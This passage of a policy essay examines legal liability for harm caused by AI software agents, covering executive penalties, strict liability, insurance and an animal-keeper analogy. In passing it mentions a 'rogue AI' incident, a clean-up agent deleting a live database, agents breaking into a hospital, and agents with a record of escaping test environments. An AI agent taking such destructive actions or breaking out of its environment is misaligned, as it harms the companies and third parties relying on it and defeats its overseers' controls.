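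Penalties on individuals can influence people whose interests differ from their company's. An executive may collect a bonus for launching early and leave before an accident happens, so a personal fine such as Carlos Abarca's may influence her more than a larger fine on the company. Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison, and Florida's attorney general has named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a suit against the company. Executives may respond by putting a subordinate's name on every approval. A personal penalty should therefore depend on what the person controlled and knew, as Abarca's did.

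### Proposals for new rules

Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, who would then pay for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness. Victims would no longer need to reconstruct decisions made inside a company. Strict liability also affects whether a company uses dangerous software at all. In the example above, the software still causes $1 million of expected harm a year after the company buys the control. Suppose the software earns the company $2.5 million a year before the cost of the control. Under negligence, the careful company doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it makes $0.5 million while other people lose $1 million. Under strict liability, the company would lose $0.5 million, so it would stop using the software.

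The objection to developer liability is that a developer would pay for things it couldn't control. The clean-up agent's provider, for example, didn't connect it to the live database. If the provider had to pay for everything, the retailer would have less reason to restrict the agent's permissions. One answer is to make the deployer strictly liable to outsiders and let it recover from the developer where the software was defective. That would require removing or overriding the "solely responsible" terms, which would otherwise prevent the deployer from recovering anything.

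Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability. Hawley's bill with Murphy appears milder, because it makes liability depend on recklessness or missing safeguards. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill, even if its agents broke into a hospital.

A proposal from Harvard models liability for software agents on liability for animals. The comparison is attractive because animals, like agents, act by themselves and can't be sued. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger pays for any harm that comes from its dangerous nature, however strong the cage was. A dog's owner pays without proof of carelessness only if he knew or had reason to know that the particular dog was dangerous, although many American states now have stricter rules on bites. By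 analogy, a company might be liable without proof of carelessness for harm caused by an agent with a record of breaking out of test environments, but liable for harm caused by an agent that sorts invoices only if the company was careless.

The comparison with a dog and its owner fits software badly in two respects. A dog's owner usually knows it better than anyone else does, but a retailer may have used its software agent for a month while the provider has seen the agent fail at a hundred other companies. A dog also remains the same animal, but a provider can replace the agent's model. Somebody then has to decide whether the old version's record applies to the new one, and a provider could release new versions partly to escape a bad record.

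Singapore published a discussion paper on liability in May 2026. Such a paper lets a government hear from companies and victims before it commits itself, which is sensible while the technology changes every few months. But a discussion paper gives nobody a right to compensation, so people who suffer losses in the meantime have to seek it through existing routes.

Compulsory insurance would cover harm caused by companies that can't pay for it, as it does for drivers. It could also make controls worth buying. An insurer that covers the whole $100 million harm would have to charge at least $5 million a year without the control and $1 million with it, so spending $2 million on the control would cut the company's premium by $4 million. But the insurer has to verify that the control works. If it charges every company the same premium, an insured company has even less reason to be careful than an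 uninsured one.

The main objection is that software accidents may not be independent. Suppose 10,000 retailers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a deletion that costs $420,000. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and the total will rarely be far from $42 million. If all 10,000 use the same agent and a bad update causes the deletions, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $4.2 billion in a day. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive having to pay that much at once. Insurers could reduce this risk by limiting how many of their customers run the same model, much as they avoid insuring every house on one flood plain.
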